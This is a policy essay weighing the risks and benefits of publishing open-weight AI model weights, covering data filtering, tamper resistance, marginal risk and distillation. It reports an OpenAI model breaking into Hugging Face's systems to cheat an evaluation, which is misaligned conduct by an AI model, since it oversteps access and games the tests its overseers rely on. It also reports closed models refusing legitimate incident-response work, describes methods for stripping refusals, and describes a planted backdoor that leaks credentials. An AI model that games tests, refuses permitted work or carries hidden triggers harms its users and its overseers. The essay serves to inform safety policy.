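According to P2, nobody can keep the safeguards on published weights or undo the release. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can almost certainly no longer monitor and ban users, or withdraw or repair every copy. Trained-in refusals are also hard to preserve, but developers may be able to build other kinds of safety into the weights that are harder to remove.

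### What the developer loses

In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. DeepSeek could have caught and banned the hackers only if they had used the model through its own service.

A developer can do some monitoring before it publishes a model's weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, which gave it up to twelve days to see how customers tried to use the model. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security before publishing the weights, and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. A delay like this helps with problems that appear quickly, but an attacker who knows the weights are coming can wait until they are published.

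People can cheaply remove the refusals from current open-weight models, and many users can download a version that someone else has already modified. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of versions without safeguards on Hugging Face, including hundreds of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Some models refuse very little even before anyone modifies them. Forkast reports that in the British and American test of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack networks.

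Refusals are fragile because developers add them through fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves them intact. A model trained to refuse a question about a toxin still contains the information needed to answer it.

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button", since anyone who prefers an old version to a safer new one can keep it. This probably matters less for hacking than for biological threats. A model that can break into today's browsers becomes somewhat less useful to criminals as people fix the flaws it can find, but knowledge of how to make a disease more dangerous doesn't go out of date in the same way.

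### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If refusals only hide what a model knows, a developer could try to keep it from ever learning the dangerous parts. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this for biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on all the text and others on a filtered version.

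The researchers designed the filter to work in two stages. First, a program searched each document for words from a list drawn from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. More than nine in ten documents passed. A small language model could then read the rest and choose which to remove. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the program had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.4% from the final part. Even the two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

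The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology, which stand in for knowledge about weapons without being dangerous themselves. A model can get 46% of the public version right without knowing the subject, by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version, in which the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. However, the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of that check because those subjects overlapped with the dangerous material, so a virologist might well find a filtered model less useful.

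More importantly, the researchers tested whether someone could put the knowledge back. They trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still did poorly on the questions. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps, often far fewer. Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks*.

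That statement is too strong. The attack took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $130 at the rental prices that Tom's Hardware quoted for running GLM-5.3. It also used very little text. If the documents removed from the main part of training were of average length, they contained about 42 billion tokens, well over a hundred times as much as the attack used, though much of that text was harmless. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run thousands more. They think good training text would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost would deter most individuals but not a government.

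Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing knowledge at the time of use. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions, each based on a scientific abstract. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory but other people would find hard without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract with the question. A model that can search the web could find such material itself.

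O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. This is only partly convincing, because a beginner might find the right paper and not understand it, and language models are good at explaining difficult papers. The experiment also used small models that were less capable than other open models of similar size, so it doesn't show how well a filtered model with hundreds of times as many weights could fill the gaps by reasoning.

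### Training a model to resist changes

Other researchers have tried to make safeguards in finished models harder to undo. One method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful text, but not ordinary text, disrupts its internal calculations. O'Brien and colleagues compared this method with filtering.

| What the attacker does | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on dangerous biology | Mostly holds | Fails |
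| Trains it on ordinary encyclopedia text | Holds | Fails |
| Supplies a passage containing the answer | Fails | Holds |
| Trains it and supplies the passage | Fails | Fails |

The second row means that a company could undo circuit breaking by accident while adapting a model for ordinary work. The two methods have different weaknesses, and combining them protected models against some attacks better than either method alone. But the combination still failed when the attacker both trained the model and supplied the passage.

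The researchers did not test another well-known method of tamper-resistant training, because earlier studies had found that further training could undo it and that it made models write badly. They also tried teaching models false biology, hoping to make the true version harder to learn. This often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because even false biology taught them how to guess. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel think it is far too early to dismiss such techniques. That is reasonable advice on what research to fund, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights now can't rely on a method that might work later.

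A newer idea is modular training, in which the developer trains the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a separate part of the weights, then deletes that part before publishing the rest. One training run could produce a complete model for trusted customers and a reduced one for everybody else, whereas filtering requires training two models. In its July statement on open weights, Anthropic described its modular training research with the company AE Studio as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, but gave no results.

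Modular training would work only if the remaining weights hadn't also learned the dangerous knowledge. Researchers can check this by deleting the separate module, training the remaining weights on dangerous text, and measuring how quickly the knowledge returns. Until a large model passes that test, modular training is only a possible future exception to P2.

### Why hacking skill is harder to remove

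Moonshot has tried something like filtering on a leading model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

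It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. Most of the scores below come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The GLM-5.3 score comes from ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

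| Open-weight model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security data (unreleased) | 90.5% |

Removing the data cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3:

$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} \approx 0.17.$$

Even that may overstate the effect. Every score in the table matches a whole number of tasks out of 21, which suggests that the test had only 21 tasks. If so, the model with the security data solved 19 and the released one solved 17, a difference that could easily be luck. Alex Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, writes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the released model is only a few points behind that closed model on one important test.

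According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights that were better at hacking than any existing model. The company says K3.1 Pro meets this goal because it remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But a model that meets this goal can still be very good at breaking into computers.

The experiment is also a weaker test of filtering than the one in biology. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security. Moonshot compared two finished models, which doesn't show how easily someone else could restore the lost skill with further training.

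Still, filtering probably works less well for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. A model that has read nothing about a particular virus usually can't work out the missing facts from its knowledge of chemistry. Hacking relies much more on ordinary programming. Someone repairing a program may need to notice that it writes data past the end of the reserved memory, and an attacker looks for the same mistake. A developer could remove programming tasks from the training data too, but few people would want the resulting model.

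An attacker also supplies much of the necessary information. In Moonshot's test, the model was given the source code, so it didn't need to recall anything about the flaw. Filtering failed in biology in a similar situation, when the answer was provided along with the question.

Even in biology, a partial filter may achieve little, because removing half the documents that mention a fact still leaves plenty to learn it from. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI cut its use of several biology datasets by about half when training gpt-oss. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. After OpenAI removed both models' refusals, they did about equally well on biology tests.

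### OpenAI's test of the worst case

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and test how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. If the model can't do serious harm without safeguards, it matters much less that users can remove them.

OpenAI tested what a technically skilled attacker could do with gpt-oss, assuming the attacker had at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't build such a model from scratch. It made a version that refused almost nothing, and used its own best training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

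For biology, the model was trained on specialist material and taught to use a web browser. It scored above the expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats but remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model tested without its refusals, on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the rest. In separate tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

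OpenAI trained gpt-oss to hack using 264 practice challenges from security competitions. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would risk discovery on a live network. On five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and misusing tools, so more hacking practice didn't help much.

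OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how these results supported release. The company's internal safety group concluded that an attacker couldn't raise the model to the level OpenAI calls "High" in either field. In biology, that level means giving beginners real help in creating known threats. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests.

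Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that this approach relies on a moving target and had no external oversight. The first criticism applies only to the comparison with other open models, because the "High" level doesn't move when a competitor publishes something stronger. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level. The criticism about oversight is more serious because, although SecureBio ran some of the tests, OpenAI defined the "High" level and decided whether to release. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable tests.

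The test may have made gpt-oss look safer than it is, because OpenAI used fairly simple tools and little specialist data, and did not try adding back the biology texts it had filtered out of the training data. But OpenAI gave the malicious training only to gpt-oss and not to the competing open models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do.

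The test was good evidence for releasing gpt-oss in 2025, but a developer of a leading open-weight model would be unlikely to get the same result for hacking now. Kimi K3 has already completed a full attack on a simulated network without any malicious training. A worst-case test also measures only what an attacker could do with the training methods available at the time, and the weights remain public as those methods improve. Weights that passed their test a year earlier could become much better at hacking with further training, as GLM-5.2's base model did when Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on it. In November, Alibaba avoided the problem by announcing its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

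## Marginal risk and the benefits of open release

Whether Z.ai should have published GLM-5.3's weights depends on more than the model's ability to build attacks. Criminals already had other tools, and programmers, researchers and security teams also have uses for the model. P3 is the claim that the added harm outweighs the benefits of openness, so testing it means estimating both how much harm a release adds and what people would lose without it.

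### Added compared with what

Marginal risk is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it:

$$R = \mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid \text{release}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid \text{no release}]$$

In a hypothetical example, gangs try to break into 1,000 small firms a year, and each success costs the victim $1 million. With only web search and ordinary hacking tools, they succeed 10% of the time, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. Older open-weight models raise their success rate to 15%, and closed models they manage to misuse raise it to 18%. A developer then publishes a stronger open-weight model, which raises the rate to 20%.

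| What attackers have without the release | Harm without it | Harm with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and ordinary tools | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| Older open-weight models as well | $150 million | $200 million | $50 million |
| Closed models they can misuse as well | $180 million | $200 million | $20 million |

Suppose the release also brings benefits worth $40 million a year. The added harm exceeds those benefits when the baseline is web search or older open-weight models, which suggests restricting the release. If the baseline also includes closed models, the added harm is smaller than the benefits, which suggests publishing. Including closed models fits the definition better, because "without the release" covers every tool that attackers would still have.

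Filters and bans can limit how freely attackers use closed models, though. If these limits held the gangs to a 15.5% success rate without the new model, the model's marginal risk would be $45 million, more than the benefits. Better safeguards on closed models therefore strengthen the case against an open release.

The size of the existing risk matters too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the same percentage rise in deaths matters much more for a common cause, such as heart attacks, than for a rare one, such as shark attacks.

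### The 2024 conclusions and the 2026 tests

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied the concept of marginal risk, which nuclear and transport regulators already used, to open weights. Their framework covers the threat, the existing level of risk, the existing defences, the risk that open models add, how easily defenders could respond, and the analyst's assumptions. They checked seven published studies of misuse and found that six left out at least one of these parts. For example, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens without considering that the same information is on the internet.

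Their own estimates varied by threat. Open image models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt a model to a particular victim and run it on a laptop. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this, and security teams could use the same tools.

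The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took a similar view that year. Its *Recommendations* found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, set a threshold for each risk, and keep the option of acting. It also wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time open-weight models take to match a new ability of closed models, because restrictions work best before any open-weight model has that ability.

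For hacking, the 2026 tests have removed much of the reason for that caution. Open-weight models can now build working attacks, and CrowdStrike has reported hackers using an open-weight model. British and American agencies also measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, and for hacking the lag is only a few months. The evidence on biology has changed much less.

However, the new tests mostly measure what models can do, which is only part of assessing marginal risk. In Z.ai's own testing, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.5% for the closed GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 added a lot to what open-weight models could do, but perhaps nothing for an attacker who could already use GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards. The scores don't measure how many attackers could do that, or how many more break-ins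 would follow.

Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates added harm for several kinds of cybercrime, but its baseline is a world without useful AI, so it can't isolate the effect of one release. A better test would give groups of equally skilled people different tools, including closed models that can be misused, and compare how far each group got.

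Opponents of restriction think the baseline for measuring marginal risk is already high. *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, says that within weeks of the Mythos announcement, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same codebases using older open-weight models, with many of them working in parallel. This is good evidence that keeping one model private doesn't prevent others from gaining a similar ability. But the firms were searching code in which Mythos had already found flaws, which may have made the work easier, and finding a flaw is only part of an attack.

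### Many small releases

Comparing each model only with its predecessors has a serious weakness. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises expected harm by less than 15%, and ten developers in turn publish models that each raise it by 10%. Expected harm has then grown by a factor of

$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6,$$

although nobody broke the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth of this kind and calls comparing each open-weight release with the last a "slippery slope". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers often don't make clear whether their baseline includes the AI models already available, and recommends that they do.

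This affects closed models as well. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered competitors' models when judging their own. Some could relax their safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. Meta counted a model as critical only if the harm it could enable would not occur without it. Under that test, once one dangerous model is public, a second, equally dangerous model would not count as critical. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

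A fixed baseline captures the gradual rise in total harm, but it can overstate the effect of blocking a single model. If expected harm started at $100 million a year, it would be about $236 million after nine of the ten releases and $259 million after the tenth. Blocking only the tenth model would prevent about $24 million of harm a year, even though the total has risen by $159 million. A government should use the smaller figure when deciding about that one model, and the larger figure when writing a rule that would stop all ten.

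### Cost, competition and control

The benefits of releasing a model's weights, like the risks, should be measured against what people could do without that model. NTIA discussed restricting weights when marginal risks "substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". Blocking one dangerous model would leave people free to use all the weaker ones, so they would lose only the benefits that the weaker models can't provide.

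There is good evidence that open models can save money. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. But some closed models are also cheap. On one general index, xAI's Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 both cost $0.84 a task, and Grok scored a point higher. Competition from open models may have helped push down the prices of closed ones, but these figures can't show whether it did.

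Companies like Revolut could keep most of their savings if governments restricted only a few models and older ones remained good enough. But hacking skill is hard to separate from programming skill, so a rule aimed at models that are good at hacking would probably cover the best open-weight coding models.

The argument that open-weight models give users more control became easier to make in June 2026. According to R Street, the US Commerce Department used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide on 12 June, and they stayed offline for 18 days. A company that had built its product on Fable could do nothing about the shutdown, but officials cannot switch off a model that runs on a company's own machines. Kapoor and colleagues add that keeping data in-house is particularly important in fields such as healthcare and finance, where rules may limit how organisations store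 or transfer it.

Users who take control of a model also take on the provider's security work. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint warning about this from Microsoft and Nvidia, which both signed the July letter. It also describes an experiment in which the company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When given its trigger, the altered model output a project's passwords and keys. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the experiment is not evidence that Alibaba's original model was compromised. It shows why a company should check that its copy matches the one the developer published, for example with a cryptographic signature.

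### Safety research and concentrated power

Some safety research is impossible without access to a model's weights. AISI, which warns about the risks of open release, says that part of its work on model transparency depends on such releases. Researchers needed Llama's weights to obtain the probabilities they used to measure how much of a Harry Potter novel it had memorised. Kapoor and colleagues say that providers regularly retire closed models, which prevents others from repeating experiments. They also say that built-in safeguards can block legitimate studies, such as simulations of how people abuse each other online. Artzi calls open models a "lifeline" for academic research, including his own.

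In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. Researchers can do much of their safeguard research on models that nobody proposes to restrict, or with confidential access to a closed model's weights. But a finding about a small model may not hold for a much stronger one, and a company that grants access can choose who gets it. Restricting only the most capable models would therefore hinder this research, but only to a limited extent.

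The last of these benefits, less concentration of power, is the hardest to measure. The letter published by Microsoft argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. David Sacks, in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), called the leading closed laboratories a "duopoly". Kapoor and colleagues are also concerned about who decides what a model may say. The developer of a closed model makes that decision for every customer, whereas people who download an open-weight model can change its behaviour.

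Open weights spread power only to a limited extent. They do little about concentration among chipmakers, as Kapoor and colleagues concede, and few organisations can afford to train a leading model. If thousands of companies build on the same open-weight model, they also share its flaws. Still, someone who fears that two companies will control the most useful technology could reasonably accept more crime to prevent it, and testing how well models can hack would not show that choice to be wrong.

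### The Hugging Face investigation

The best evidence that open weights help defenders comes from Hugging Face, the site that hosts many of them. In July 2026 an AI agent uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted to use an AI model to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. They tried leading closed models first, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused.

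The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It rebuilt the timeline, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours rather than the usual days. No attack data or credentials left the company.

Five days after the disclosure, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its model had broken in to find information that would help it cheat on an evaluation. The attacker was therefore a closed model run by its own developer, which supports the letter's claim that closed models aren't inherently safe. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that safety needed "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company depends on open models, but its account of the refusals is specific and consistent with what OpenAI reported.

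Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Providers could fix part of the problem by verifying security teams in advance and giving them models that refuse less. OpenAI runs such a scheme, but a team has to apply before an attack and would still send its data to an outside company. GLM-5.2 had also been public for a month, and a rule that blocked only stronger models would have left Hugging Face with the same tool.

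Sacks gave a similar example, saying that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to fix. But he wrote this on 19 July, eight days before Moonshot published K3's weights, so whoever fixed the bugs presumably used Moonshot's service. K3's advantage in that case was weaker safeguards, which a closed model could also have.

### Whether wide access favours defenders

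The letter argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models. Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* quotes Andrei Kucharavy, security lead for the Swiss model Apertus, who thinks open models could help those without access to restricted systems such as Mythos. Delangue adds that a defence against one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

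A hacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them. But defenders can examine their own code before anyone else sees it, monitor their own networks, and fix flaws permanently. When Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low in 2024, they relied on these defensive advantages and assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers. Publishing the weights of a leading model weakens that assumption, because both sides get the model on the same day.

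Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds both views. His company signed the July letter, but in August he warned in *The Defender's Window* that an open-weight model due at the end of the month (he linked to GLM-5.3) would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Yet he thinks AI may eventually favour defenders, because models will write safer code and prove mathematically that software behaves as intended. He cites an inspection of his personal website, in which GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour.

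Brockman's website is a poor guide to a hospital's network because he owned the whole site and could accept every change at once. He also used a closed model. His example supports giving defenders capable AI, but that doesn't necessarily require publishing the weights.

Defence may be much harder in biology than in software, where people can install an update. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He presents this as a question to test before release. The evidence that current open-weight models could give such help is weak. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet, though those studies tested models from early 2024 or earlier.

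Even a tiny probability could dominate the calculation. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion and a release added a 1 in 100,000 chance of one each year, the expected harm would be

$$\$10 \text{ trillion} \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = \$100 \text{ million a year},$$

which is more than the invented benefits in the earlier example. No experiment could distinguish a probability that small from zero. People who agree about every test result can therefore still disagree about P3.

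### How much a few months can do

In a cybersecurity plan published in April, OpenAI said a head start for defenders was meant to turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage. A coalition that included AI, cloud and security companies made the same point in August. In an open letter reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, it warned of a "limited window" to protect hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical services.

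Whether the window is long enough depends on how quickly a flaw can go from discovery to repair. Defenders are safe from a particular flaw only if

$$t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{fix}} + t_{\text{install}} < t_{\text{gap}}.$$

If defenders find a flaw in 30 days, the software's maker takes another 30 to write a fix, and users install it within 45, the process takes 105 days, just inside a four-month gap. A hospital that updates its equipment once a year could install the fix ten months after the gap ends. Publishing the fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, as in the Firefox experiment, so users who are slow to install it may be in more danger after it is published than before.

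The head start that a closed model gives defenders also helps only those with access to the model and the people who use their software. If Anthropic gives Mythos to a browser maker, everyone who updates the browser benefits. A small company that wrote its own booking system gets no help from this, and may first get a comparable model when an open release also gives one to criminals. The company could then use the model to find flaws in its system, but criminals could use it to attack that system.

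*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws, called "Black October", that security teams were struggling to keep up with. Lambert nevertheless thought this looked like the system working, since more people were repairing software. A rise in disclosed flaws is ambiguous evidence, because defenders who use AI well will also find more flaws. The number of flaws that attackers exploited before users installed the fix would be more informative.

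Each new closed model may also find flaws that the previous one missed, in which case defenders will repeatedly have to fix new flaws before attackers can exploit them. If Brockman is right about safer code, there will be fewer flaws to find and a lead of a few months will become more valuable. Until then, extra time helps most when an open-weight model about to be released is much more capable than what attackers can already use. Z.ai's two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3's weights was long enough to warn some software makers but much too short for most hospitals to act on the warning.

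A lead of a few months would help even less against a biological threat if vaccines took years to develop and distribute. Governments would need vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring for new diseases largely in place before anyone released a model that could help create such a threat.

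## Whether distillation is a reason to restrict open weights

None of the premises of the restriction argument depends on how a developer trained its model. In July 2026, though, the accusations against Moonshot gave people in Washington another reason to act against open weights. Fedasiuk describes a camp that wants to restrict Chinese models or keep them off American infrastructure, and that counts the theft of intellectual property among its reasons. Written out as an argument, that reason has three premises:

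- D1: Leading open-weight models owe their dangerous abilities to unauthorised distillation.
- D2: Distillation carries over a model's abilities but not its safeguards.
- D3: Restricting open release would stop the copying, or the harm that comes from it.

The conclusion is that distillation is a reason to restrict open weights. Few people defend all three premises. Anthropic's February post relied on D2, for example, but Amodei opposes a ban on open weights.

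D1 goes well beyond the evidence. Toner told the Senate that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training but can't be used to steal a whole model, and that it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. The case is even weaker for hacking, since Moonshot attributed K3.1 Pro's skill to its own training. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may even explain why K3 was poor at building exploits. Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation is a guess, since Moonshot may have trained K3 less on such tasks. If it is right, K3 gained general and programming skills from Claude but not the dangerous skill of building exploits.

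### Whether safeguards survive copying

D2 is mainly about refusals, because a student model can't acquire filters, monitoring or account bans from its teacher's answers. Moonshot would have to build these safeguards itself whether or not it had copied Claude.

A student model learns to refuse requests only if its training data includes refusals. A distiller who sends Claude a million programming tasks will collect almost no refusals, so the student will get little training in declining requests. A distiller who also sends dangerous requests can train on the refusals or discard them. DeepSeek may have copied a kind of restraint on purpose. According to Anthropic's February post, it had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

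The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilled models keep strong coding skills but learn little or none of the original's safety training. Some experiments support this. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained an open-weight student model on harmless answers from a medical teacher model. The student acquired much of the medical skill but gave unsafe answers to 86% of the test prompts, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for the student before training. Because the teacher had few safeguards to pass on, the more informative comparison is between the student before and after training, which shows that it lost refusals it already had.

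Ordinary fine-tuning can also do that, so it is important to separate the two effects. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small models that already refused most harmful requests on a standard set of harmless instructions. Some versions learned only from the reference answers, and others also learned from the probabilities of a larger model in the same family. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on one test, HarmBench.

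| Student model | Before training | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled | Distilled on plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

The training text for the third and fourth columns included the markers that chatbots use to show who is speaking, and the text for the last column omitted them. Distillation weakened refusals more than fine-tuning without a teacher did in Llama and Gemma, but not in Qwen. On another test, Gemma's figure rose from 16% to 53% without a teacher and to 51% with one. Part of the loss attributed to distillation in D2 therefore comes from a general weakness of trained-in refusals, and a formatting detail can affect refusals as much as the teacher does.

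Other experiments had mixed or better results. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from a reasoning teacher leaked private information half the time under one kind of attack, while ordinary instruction-trained models leaked it 97% of the time. But the distilled models also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, up from 0.5%.

A developer can also distil safety deliberately. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a small teacher whose developers had built safety material into its pre-training. They trained the student on its own answers to safety-related prompts, a method called on-policy distillation. When they later fine-tuned the student on maths problems, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by 5 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a model that had received only ordinary safety training. The student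 also averaged 48% on general tests, compared with the teacher's 27%. The method also worked with larger students from another model family.

However, this method requires the teacher's probabilities and a developer who wants a safer model. Someone harvesting Claude through false accounts gets only text, and may not care about safety. D2 fairly describes what happens when a distiller asks only for skills and adds no safety training afterwards, but it isn't true of distillation in general. Anthropic stated flatly in its February post that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards". Its later support page is more accurate, because it states only that such models can gain abilities without the safeguards.

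D2 also matters less for open-weight models than for closed ones. A criminal who can remove K3's refusals has little reason to care whether Moonshot copied them from Claude. Missing refusals matter more to a school that installs the model unchanged, or to customers of a closed service, whose provider could have kept the refusals.

### What a restriction would stop

Restricting the publication of weights doesn't stop distillers from using false accounts. A company that can't publish its model can still train it on answers collected from a competitor's model and sell access through an API. Anthropic attributed the largest such collection it has reported to Alibaba, which has since kept the weights of its newest flagship model private.

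A ban on using Chinese models in the United States might deter copying, because the companies would lose American customers. But anyone can host downloaded weights, so much of the burden would fall on American hosting companies and their customers. In July, 179 start-ups wrote to the administration that a broad ban would work like "a tax on intelligence" and that officials should consider a ban only for government use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure over China’s AI surge amid ‘distillation’ accusations*. The sanctions Fedasiuk favours would be more precise, because they would target companies that committed fraud. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its export blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

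An American ban would do even less to prevent crime. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei points out that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Lambert adds that criminals can easily get the models anyway if China doesn't ban them too. The technology editor quoted in Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* prefers stronger defences because you "can't stop software at the border".

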